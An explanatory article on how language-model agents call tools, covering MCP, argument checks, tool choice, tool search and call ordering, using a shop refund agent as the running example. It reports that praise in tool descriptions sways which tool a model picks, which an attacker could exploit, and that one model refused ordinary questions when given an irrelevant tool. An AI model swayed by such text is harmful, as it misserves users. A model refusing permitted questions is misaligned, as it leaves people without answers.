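# Tool calling by language-model agents: choice, order, shared use and safety checks

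## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can draft an apology to a customer, but it cannot by itself look up the customer's order or issue a refund. Developers therefore give the model tools, which are functions or web services, along with a description of each. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments. Other software then runs the tool. A language-model agent is a system that works through a task by making tool calls, reading the results and choosing what to do next.

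An ordinary program called the harness sends text to the model and picks the tool calls out of the reply. It runs the calls or forwards them to a service that can, then returns the results to the model.

For example, a customer writes to an online shop to say that a 40-dollar desk lamp, order A-1043, never arrived, and asks for a refund. The shop's customer-service agent has six tools: `get_order`, `get_customer`, `check_policy`, `check_shipment`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. It looks up the order first.

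### One call from start to finish

The harness sends the model the customer's message together with a definition of each tool. A definition consists mainly of a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which tool servers describe tools and receive calls, the definition of `get_order` could look like this:

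```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order. Returns item, price, customer number and status.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "For example A-1043" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema requires one string argument and allows no others. The model never receives the tool's code. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude has only the schema and the result. If `get_order` silently skipped orders older than a year and the description didn't mention it, the model would have no way of knowing.

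The model receives tool definitions as text, like everything else. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for its GPT models, explains that OpenAI's software writes them in a syntax it has trained the models on and inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that accompanies a conversation. The definitions therefore take up room in the context, the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time, and developers pay for them as input.

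The model then writes its reply. Here the reply contains a call:

```json
{ "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1043" } }
```

At this point nobody has looked anything up. The model has stopped writing, and the response carries a marker (in Anthropic's interface, a stop reason of `tool_use`) from which the harness can tell that a call is waiting. The harness reads the name and the arguments, checks them against the schema, and runs the matching function, in this case a database query. It packages the answer as a result:

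```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "A-1043: desk lamp, 40 dollars, customer C-218, status shipped"
  }],
  "isError": false
}
```

Next the harness makes a second request to the model. In the flow that Anthropic describes, this request contains the original messages, the model's call and the result, so the model can continue with the order in its context. It might call `check_shipment` to find out where the parcel went, or write to the customer. A reply may also contain several calls at once, which raises the question of which to run first. The harness repeats the cycle for as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`. Any other stop reason ends the loop, but the agent may not have finished the job, because the model may have reached its output limit or refused.

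*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, distinguishes two kinds of error in tool calls. A request that is malformed or names a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which the model is unlikely to be able to fix. A well-formed request that the tool cannot fulfil, such as a search for an order number that matches nothing, produces an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a written explanation. The specification recommends that harnesses pass the second kind on to the model, because the explanation often contains what the model needs to correct its arguments.

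### Checking the arguments

A check against the schema catches a missing order number or a misspelt argument name. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which constrains the model to follow the schema as it writes the arguments. To use it, the developer has to mark every field as required and forbid additional ones.

A call can pass both checks and still concern the wrong order. For example, the refund agent may take an order number from an earlier complaint by the same customer, and that number is a valid string. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a similar error with a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", a model may fill in "New York, NY", which is also a valid string. Anthropic reports that its Opus models are much more likely to ask for a missing value, while its Sonnet models sometimes infer one, but it guarantees neither behaviour.

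One remedy is to give the model fewer parameters to fill in. If a customer opens the chat from an order's page, the application already has the order number. OpenAI advises developers in this case to define a refund tool with no order parameter and insert the number in code. This prevents the model from choosing the wrong order, though it can still propose a refund at the wrong time.

### The gap between the call and the action

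A tool call is a proposal, because, in Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own." When the model writes a call to `issue_refund` for 40 dollars, the shop's account does not change until some other program acts on that text. Before then, the harness can hold the call until `check_shipment` has returned, queue it because the payment service is busy, compare the amount with a limit, show it to an employee, or drop it and give the model a refusal as the result. Most methods for scheduling and checking tool calls work in this interval before the call runs.

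The interval offers protection only if the harness uses it to check the call. A harness that runs every call on arrival in practice gives the model direct control of the payment account. The developer's ability to check a call also depends on whose computer runs the tool. In most traffic on Anthropic's service, the developer's own application runs it, but Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, in a loop on its own servers. That loop may run several searches before the developer's application receives any response. The developer usually sees these calls after they have run, so a check in the developer's harness would come too late to stop them.

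Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Applications should show users the arguments before sending a call and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and a person should always be able to refuse a call. In a technical standard, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so a shop can comply with the specification without having an employee watch its refunds.

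### Reads, writes and repeated calls

How much care a tool call needs depends first on whether it only reads outside data or changes it (a write). A blind overwrite replaces a value without regard to what it was, as when a program sets an order's status to "refunded". Other writes calculate the new value from the old one, as when a payment subtracts 40 dollars from a shop's existing balance.

| Tool | What it does | Type | If it runs twice |
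|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Returns the order's details | Read | No change to the data |
| `get_customer` | Returns the customer's record | Read | No change to the data |
| `check_policy` | Returns the refund rules that apply | Read | No change to the data |
| `check_shipment` | Returns the parcel's last known position | Read | No change to the data |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money to the customer | Write that builds on the old value | The customer receives 80 dollars |
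| `send_email` | Adds a message to the customer's inbox | Write that builds on the old value | The customer receives two messages |

Neither of the agent's two writes is a blind overwrite. If `issue_refund` also set the order's status to "refunded", that update would be one, but the harness would still have to treat the whole call as carefully as the payment requires. A tool's classification depends on what its code does, and its name can be misleading. For example, if a carrier built `check_shipment` so that a query about a late parcel automatically opened a claim, the tool would be a write. MCP allows servers to attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

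The last column of the table concerns idempotence. A call is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. If the call applies a function *f* to the state of the data, the condition is *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Setting a status to "refunded" is idempotent because the status is "refunded" after the first run and after the second, whatever it was before. Paying 40 dollars from an account is not idempotent, because a starting balance of *b* falls to *b* − 40 after one run and *b* − 80 after two.

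Some idempotent writes build on existing data instead of blindly overwriting it. For example, adding the label *lamp* to an order's set of labels keeps the other labels, and repeating the call changes nothing further because *lamp* is already there. The definition of idempotence assumes that nothing else happens between the repetitions. Suppose the agent sets the status to "refunded", an employee then changes it to "disputed", and the harness sends the agent's original call again. The second run erases the employee's entry, even though the call is idempotent.

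### History

Researchers had language models act through outside software before the present interfaces existed. In 2022 Yao and colleagues, in *ReAct*, prompted models to alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search, whose results were then added to the text. Early in 2023 Schick and colleagues, in *Toolformer*, trained a model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other services into its own output. Function calling became a commercial product on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a request called for a function and to return the arguments as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, a blog note of the same day, described the process still used today, in which the model returns a description of the function to call,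 and the developer's code runs the function and sends the result back to the model. Model developers later adopted somewhat different formats. For instance, OpenAI's current interface puts a tool's schema in a field named `parameters`, while Anthropic's uses `input_schema`. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts that Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems.

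### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for communication between an AI application and the servers that offer it tools. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many kinds of devices. A harness sends a server `tools/list` to get the tool definitions and `tools/call` to run a tool, and the server answers both in a fixed format. The refund agent could get `get_order` and `get_customer` from a server in front of the shop's database, `check_shipment` from the carrier and `issue_refund` from a payment company, without needing separate connecting code for each. The payment company could offer the same server to other shops.

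A server may adapt its list of tools to the caller's permissions. For example, the payment server could leave `issue_refund` off the list if the caller's credential doesn't allow payments, and the model would not be told that the tool exists.

According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol does not dictate how an application uses its model, so the model and the harness still determine which tools to call and in what order. The host, the protocol's term for the application that contains the harness, is responsible for security policy and users' consent.

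MCP has spread widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's software libraries are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026 an MCP client had to open every connection with a handshake, in which the client and server agreed on the protocol version and their capabilities. The server could then issue a session number. According to the project's preview of the new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client had to repeat this number in every later request, which tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued it. Large services run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them, so operators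 had to either route each client back to the same copy or give all copies a shared store of sessions. Not every server had this problem, because session numbers were optional, as *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) points out.

The revision removed both. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release announcement, describes the new protocol as stateless, meaning that each request contains all the information a server needs to process it. The model's call to `get_order` now leaves the harness in a form like this:

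```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1043" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "refund-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Any copy of the server can answer the request. The client's name and version are only for display and debugging. The protocol does not verify them, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* advises servers not to rely on them for security decisions.

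Scale and confusion both motivated the change. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, argued that sessions still had no consistent meaning across clients after more than a year in the specification. He proposed replacing them with handles, which are identifiers that a server creates and the model passes back as ordinary arguments. For example, a server that keeps a shopping basket returns a basket number from one tool and requires it in every later call that adds an item. This makes the connection between the calls visible to the model and to any software that inspects them. The model must also copy the number correctly. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers that require a login should check the caller's rights on every call rather than accept possession of a handle as proof of permission.

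Two other changes affect checking. When a server needs an answer from the user during a call, such as confirmation of a payment, it now returns a result of type `input_required` with its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web, must also now include the tool's name in a header, a labelled line outside the main body of the message. A gateway between the harness and the server can then block or count calls to `issue_refund` without opening the body. It can read the refund amount this way only if the server's developer has marked that argument to be copied into a header, which the specification permits for whole numbers but not for decimals.

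"Stateless" describes only the messages. The shop's orders and bank balance still persist between calls. If a connection breaks and the client sends `issue_refund` again, a second copy of the server may receive what looks like a complete, new request, and it will pay another 40 dollars unless the payment system detects the repeat.

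## How does an agent decide which tool to call?

Before the harness can check or run a call, the model must decide whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to give it. It makes these decisions the same way it writes prose, by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text before it. When the message about the missing lamp arrives, the model may begin an ordinary sentence, or it may write the marker that opens a tool call. If it writes the marker, it then writes the tool's name, such as `get_order`, followed by the order number.

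For a message that requires a call, the chance of a correct one is a product:

P(correct call) = P(a call) × P(right tool | a call) × P(right arguments | right tool)

The vertical bar means "given". An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of the three stages would make the correct call about 73% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

### How training shapes the decisions

Developers teach models to use tools with worked examples and with reinforcement learning. A worked example is a conversation that contains a good tool call, or a good answer without one. Training on it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, making the model more likely to write the same thing in a similar situation. Toolformer learned from such examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring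 ones more likely.

How often an agent calls tools depends largely on how its attempts are scored during training. If the scoring rule rewards only a correct final answer, an attempt with five needless calls scores the same as one with none. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool calls rose by 65% during this kind of training. When the rule also rewarded making fewer calls, they fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion weights and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, while accuracy on mathematics problems held steady. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on pairs of correct solutions to prefer the one with fewer calls, which reduced tool overuse by 82.8% and slightly improved accuracy.

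Rewarding a model for avoiding unnecessary tool calls does not necessarily teach it to pick the right tool. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes an image-and-text model trained to avoid fetching the same evidence again. Repeated fetching fell from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%, but choosing the wrong tool remained the largest failure.

### Needless and missed calls

Whether a question requires a tool depends partly on the model, since a small model may need a calculator for a sum that a large one gets right unaided. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore defined tool necessity separately for each model in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They put each question to a model ten times without tools and counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. They then offered the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems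 and a search service for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether it made a call. The table gives needless and missed calls as shares of all questions, for four small models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Arithmetic, needless | Arithmetic, missed | Factual, needless | Factual, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
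| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often, but it missed needed searches more often than it made needless ones. The definition of need is also strict, because a model counts as needing the tool even if it answers correctly nine times in ten without it, so missing some of those calls would have done no harm.

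To find the source of the errors, Cheng and colleagues examined the models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes before producing each token. On arithmetic, a simple classifier trained on these numbers could often separate the questions that required a tool from those that didn't. Most of the errors arose between this internal signal and the written output. The model might not call a tool when the signal indicated that it needed one, or might call one when the signal indicated that it didn't.

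A tool may also fail to help when the model does need it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore distinguish need from utility. They define the utility of a tool on question *x* as

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, with tool) − *s*(*x*, without tool)

where *s* is the score of the answer. They asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, first without web search, then with compulsory search, and finally with the decision left to the model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with compulsory search. When it decided for itself, it searched in 32% of cases and again scored 0.85. Searching in the best 39% of cases would have raised its score to 0.94. Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller open model, never chose to search and scored 0.70, although compulsory search would have brought it to 0.83. The 0.94 is a ceiling calculated in hindsight, with both outcomes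 known for every question, so it overstates what an agent could achieve in practice.

Search also made some answers worse. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the answers that had scored low or middling without it and worsened 32% of those that had scored high. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With tools, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on easy problems and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on hard ones, though it called tools 0.86 times per easy problem and 0.88 times per hard one. The researchers used the model's scores without tools both to sort the problems by difficulty and as the baseline, so chance probably exaggerates both changes, but it could hardly explain a gain of 51 percentage points.

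*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling a model to use tools less also suppresses calls on hard tasks that require them. Asking models to reason before acting made some of them much worse. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then produced no valid call.

Wu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on each open model's activations to predict when the unaided answer would be poor, and let the classifier decide whether to call the tool. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the entity task from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79, but it lowered Mistral's score on a set of hard arithmetic problems from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether the tool would help was harder, because that depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

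### When an unused tool spoils the answer

A tool can make a model's answers less accurate even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 general-knowledge questions in ten subjects and paired each question with a related tool that could not answer it. For example, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun while offering a tool that looks up current astronomical data. Across six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

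Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% without a tool to 23.4% with one available, while Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A refund agent with the same tendency might refuse to explain what "in transit" means because none of its six tools defines shipping terms.

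A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%. Across the models, the instruction also somewhat reduced tool use on questions that required the tool. Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per condition, so differences of a point or two are meaningless, though this matters little for a drop of 76 points.

### How wording and position sway the choice

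When a model calls a tool, its choice depends heavily on the tool descriptions in its context. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several possible influences in *BiasBusters* and found that the strongest was similarity of meaning between the user's request and the tool's name and description. This favours specific descriptions. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the example of a good definition has the name `search_customer_orders` and lists what the user can search by, while the bad example has the name `query_db_orders` and only the description "Execute order query".

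Models also respond to text that gives no information about what a tool does. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tool listings, and required them to call one of the tools. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the praised tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but describes the results as provisional until independent raters assess the phrases.

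The praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that could not do the job. When one tool's numerical limit was too small for the request (for example, a maximum of 3 email recipients when the task had 120), nano chose that tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise.

Position had an even larger effect. When two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. The direction of the effect varies by model. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials.

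Blankenstein and colleagues measured such preferences among larger groups. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, wrote 100 requests for each group, and ran every request five times so that each service appeared first once. If a model chooses service *i* in a share *P*ᵢ of cases and there are *K* services, its bias is

δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

The bias score δ is the share of choices that would have to move to another service to make the distribution even. With five services, δ is 0 for an even spread and 0.8 for a model that always chooses the same one. The researchers calculated δ once for services and once for list positions, then averaged the two. The averages for their seven models ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 0.50 towards positions but only 0.25 towards particular services, so shuffling the list would spread much of its bias evenly across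 the services.

Shuffling does not remove a preference for a particular provider, and training can strengthen it. Blankenstein and colleagues showed this by further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens full of one service's descriptions. They propose using a model to filter out irrelevant tools and then choosing at random among the rest. That works only if the remaining tools are interchangeable. A shop could choose at random between two equally good parcel trackers, but not between `check_policy` and `issue_refund`.

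Wang's remedy is to state tool limits in separate fields and withhold the provider's sales text from the model. With this format, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of the trials that depended on a numerical limit, compared with 49% when the descriptions were ordinary prose that praised the weaker tool. With ordinary prose and no praise, the figure was 84%, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. An attacker who writes tool descriptions can use this sensitivity to wording to influence an agent.

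### Why large tool sets hurt

The refund agent's six definitions take up little room, but agents connected to several MCP servers can carry far more. In Anthropic's example, five servers offer 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before any work starts:

| Server | Tools | Tokens, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack (messages) | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry (software errors) | 5 | 3,000 |
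| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk (logs) | 2 | 2,000 |

A Slack definition in this example averages about 1,900 tokens and a GitHub definition about 740, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens their definitions use. The company says it has seen definitions use 134,000 tokens in its own work.

Besides using up context, a larger set of tools gives the model more chances to confuse one with another. Anthropic lists choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Its developer documentation also states that models select tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50 loaded.

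### How tool search works

Tool search lets a model load definitions when it needs them. Suppose the shop connects its agent to several hundred tools for orders, stock, accounts and advertising. With Anthropic's version, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer sends all the definitions to Anthropic's service but marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`. The service keeps these out of the model's context. The model receives the definition of the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools that the developer has chosen to load from the start, such as `get_order`.
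2. When the model reaches a step for which it has no suitable tool, it calls the search tool with a query, such as "refund payment".
3. The search tool compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and ranks the matches. Anthropic supplies one version that matches text patterns and another that uses BM25, a formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Developers can substitute a search based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
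4. The service adds the full definitions of the best matches to the context, up to five by default. The model can now write a call to `issue_refund` in the usual way.

In Anthropic's agent software, the loaded tool definitions remain available in later turns until the software shortens the part of the conversation where the model found them. After that, the model has to search again if it needs those tools.

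Each search adds an exchange with the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, loading all the tools at the start is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten with short definitions, so the six-tool refund agent doesn't need search. Search can also miss the right tool. If the model searches for "return money" and the description of `issue_refund` contains neither word, a keyword search will not find the tool, and the model cannot call it.

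Anthropic reports that, for a set of more than 50 tools, tool search reduced the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On tests with large sets of MCP tools, search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic ran these tests internally on its own product, using models from 2025. The newer model gained less, which may mean that stronger models handle long tool lists better, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

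### Retrieval that uses the calls already made

A search based only on the user's request would return the same tools at every step, though the agent needs different ones as it proceeds. Other methods use only the latest call. In *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*, Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025) describe a retriever that chooses tools based on the request and all the calls so far.

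Suppose the refund agent has called `get_order` and `check_shipment`. If the customer asked for a refund, the agent is likely to call `check_policy` and `issue_refund` next, but if the customer only asked where the parcel was, `send_email` is more likely. The latest call is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only that call could not distinguish them.

Patel and colleagues built two versions that learn from recorded examples of correct plans. The first groups similar requests, finds the group that best matches the new request, and counts which tools followed the same sequence of calls in that group. The second trains a small classifier that uses the request and the earlier calls to give each tool a probability, then keeps the tools whose probability is above a threshold. With either version, the harness can leave the unselected tools out of the model's prompt.

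The researchers tested the method on TinyAgent, a set of tasks for a personal device, and on three sets from TaskBench, which cover everyday services, machine-learning models and multimedia. They counted a plan as successful only if every tool name and argument in it was correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, with the better version of each type of retriever.

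| Dataset | No retrieval | Request or latest call only | Request and all earlier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyAgent | 5.0% | 9.2% | 16.9% |
| TaskBench, everyday services | 13.5% | 19.3% | 31.8% |
| TaskBench, machine-learning models | 5.1% | 28.0% | 35.1% |
| TaskBench, multimedia | 6.8% | 26.5% | 30.9% |

The paper's main claim is a relative improvement of 23% to 104% over static retrievers, so success rates can still be low. On TinyAgent, the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B doubled its success rate from 7.1% to 14.5%, but about six in seven of its plans were still wrong. With the classifier version, Qwen3-4B selected the right function in about 81% of individual steps on the same tasks, but a plan fails if any step or argument is wrong.

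The model in these experiments wrote its whole plan before any tool ran, so it could not react to results. The method also requires correct example plans, and its gains level off only at around 10,000 examples. The method fails on tools it has never seen, and for these Patel and colleagues suggest giving the model the complete list of tools. Anthropic's tool search needs no examples. The model writes each query with the conversation in its context, so earlier results can influence the search, but only if the model stops to search.

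### Examples for the arguments

After choosing a tool, the agent must also supply the right arguments, and a schema does not explain all the conventions that a service expects. For example, a schema may require a date as a string without showing whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic lets developers include sample calls in a tool's definition so the model can infer these conventions. In the company's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The samples make the definition longer, so they are most useful for tools with many optional or nested arguments and add little to a tool like `get_order`, which takes a single order number.

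### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known public test of these decisions. The test includes single requests, conversations with several turns, longer tasks that require memory, and cases where the model should make no call. A program checks the structure of each call, so the organisers do not have to run every tool and can cover thousands of functions. In the lamp example, this check would accept `get_order` with the argument A-1043 and reject `get_customer` with the same argument.

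Patil and colleagues found that leading models did very well on single calls but had trouble with memory and long tasks. Late in 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that large cloud models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 and GLM-4.5 led the leaderboard's fourth version by a wide margin. Declining to call a tool was still a weakness in results that Zeng and colleagues published in April 2026. When none of the tools offered was relevant, leading commercial models responded correctly 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. The study included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so newer models may do better.

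Paturi and colleagues point out that the leaderboard gives a model credit for not calling an irrelevant function, even if the model then fails to answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would score very well by that standard because it left the unnecessary tool alone in 92% of trials, but it failed to answer three questions in four. The leaderboard also does not measure whether a particular model could have managed without a relevant tool, which is the test Cheng and colleagues used to identify needless calls. Nor can checking the structure of a single call show whether the agent made it at the right time. An `issue_refund` call with the correct order number and amount looks the same whether or not the agent has first found out where the parcel is.

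## How does an agent decide the order of its calls?

An agent can choose the right tools but call them in the wrong order. If the refund agent refunds the lamp before it checks where the parcel is, the lamp may still arrive the next morning. The agent could guard against this by making one call at a time and considering each result before the next call. This is slow, though, and unnecessary when calls don't depend on each other's results.

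### Why one call has to wait for another

In a value dependency, a later call needs an argument that only an earlier call's result supplies. For example, `check_shipment` takes a tracking number, which the agent has to get from `get_order`.

In a state dependency, a later call needs a change in the world that an earlier call makes. The agent could send an email saying "We have refunded your 40 dollars" at any time, but the statement is true only after `issue_refund` has run. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of tool-using models, includes these dependencies. For example, a search for a nearby restaurant fails while the internet connection is off, so the agent has to work out that it must turn the connection on first.

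The agent may also need a result to decide whether to make a call at all. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and the agent has both as soon as `get_order` returns. It should still wait for the two checks, because they determine whether the shop owes the customer anything. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists this need as a constraint on order, alongside data and state.

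An agent can spot a value dependency in the tool definitions, because a call requires an argument that the agent can only get from another call. State dependencies are easier to miss because no argument reveals them. A call made too early may also succeed. For example, a mail server accepts an email about a refund whether or not the refund has gone through, so the agent gets no error message.

Checking the data after the run may not reveal the mistake either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a shift from testing the syntax of a call to testing the state it leaves behind. The AppWorld benchmark, for example, checks the final database, including for unintended changes. But if the agent sends the email first and the refund then succeeds, the final data may look the same as after a correct run. ToolSandbox also scores milestones during the run, which can expose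 calls made in the wrong order.

### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows the calls as points, with an arrow from each call to those that must wait for it. It can't contain a cycle, since calls that wait for each other in a circle could never start. For the refund, assume that the customer has signed in, so the application already has the customer number, and that `get_order` returns a tracking number with the other details:

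```
get_order ------> check_shipment ---+
                                    +---> issue_refund ---> send_email
get_customer ---> check_policy -----+
```

The arrows into the two checks are value dependencies. For example, `check_policy` needs the customer's country from `get_customer`. The arrows into `issue_refund` exist because the agent must decide whether to pay, and the arrow into `send_email` is a state dependency. The refund also takes its amount from `get_order`, but it doesn't need a direct arrow from that call because it already waits for `check_shipment`, which waits for `get_order`.

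Let Dep(*v*) be the set of calls with an arrow into call *v*, and *t*(*v*) the time that *v* takes. If each call starts as soon as it can, then

start(*v*) = max finish(*u*), over all *u* in Dep(*v*)

finish(*v*) = start(*v*) + *t*(*v*)

and a call with no arrows into it starts at zero. The table compares this schedule with two slower ones. In the layered schedule, the harness starts a group of calls together and waits for all of them before it starts the next group.

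| Call | Time | In sequence | In layers | When ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | 1 s | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| `get_customer` | 2 s | 1–3 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| `check_policy` | 1 s | 3–4 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| `check_shipment` | 3 s | 4–7 | 2–5 | 1–4 |
| `issue_refund` | 3 s | 7–10 | 5–8 | 4–7 |
| `send_email` | 1 s | 10–11 | 8–9 | 7–8 |

Running the calls in layers cuts the total from 11 seconds to 9. This is still one second longer than necessary, because `check_shipment` waits for `get_customer`, whose result it doesn't use. No schedule that follows the arrows can take less than 8 seconds, because the longest path, from `get_order` through `check_shipment` and `issue_refund` to `send_email`, takes 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 seconds. This path is called the critical path.

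The model's time matters more here. If the model needs 4 seconds per turn, six turns with one call each take 6 × 4 + 11 = 35 seconds, and four turns with one layer each take 4 × 4 + 9 = 25 seconds, excluding the final answer. Of the 10 seconds saved, 8 come from two fewer turns and only 2 from running tools in parallel.

### One call or several in each turn

With one call per turn, the model only has to plan the next step. It receives each result before it writes another call, so it can respond to anything unexpected. For example, if `get_order` shows that the shop has already refunded the lamp, the agent can stop.

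Many models can also write several calls in one turn. The model chooses which calls to group, and it can respond to the results only after the whole batch has returned. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) points out that no explicit scheduling policy governs this choice, so two independent calls may or may not end up in the same batch.

The harness then decides whether the calls in a batch run at the same time. In OpenHands, software for building programming agents, the developer sets a `tool_concurrency_limit`. An example in its documentation gives the main agent a limit of eight and its helpers four each. According to Feng and colleagues, some model providers encourage concurrent execution without specifying what happens when calls conflict or some fail. Others only imply, through example code, that calls run in the order written. So if the refund agent puts `issue_refund` and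 `send_email` in one batch, the harness may determine which runs first.

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, measured the effect of larger batches on research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. Before each turn, they inserted a message that told the model to make at least a given number of calls and at most one more. They used the first 100 tasks of BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. With a limit of 100 turns, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort gave these results:

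| Calls per turn | Correct answers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 45.7 |
| 2 | 68% | 27.1 |
| 3 | 68% | 23.8 |
| 5 | 60% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 63% | 15.2 |

Making three calls per turn reduced the cost of the 100 tasks from $102.50 to $65.70 and the average time per task from 1,523 seconds to 904. These savings are large, but with only 100 tasks the differences in accuracy could easily be chance. Starting with three calls per turn and later dropping to two and then one gave 74% correct answers, while letting the model choose gave 72%. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can't find the best number of calls themselves, but a difference of two tasks could also easily be chance and is weak evidence for that conclusion.

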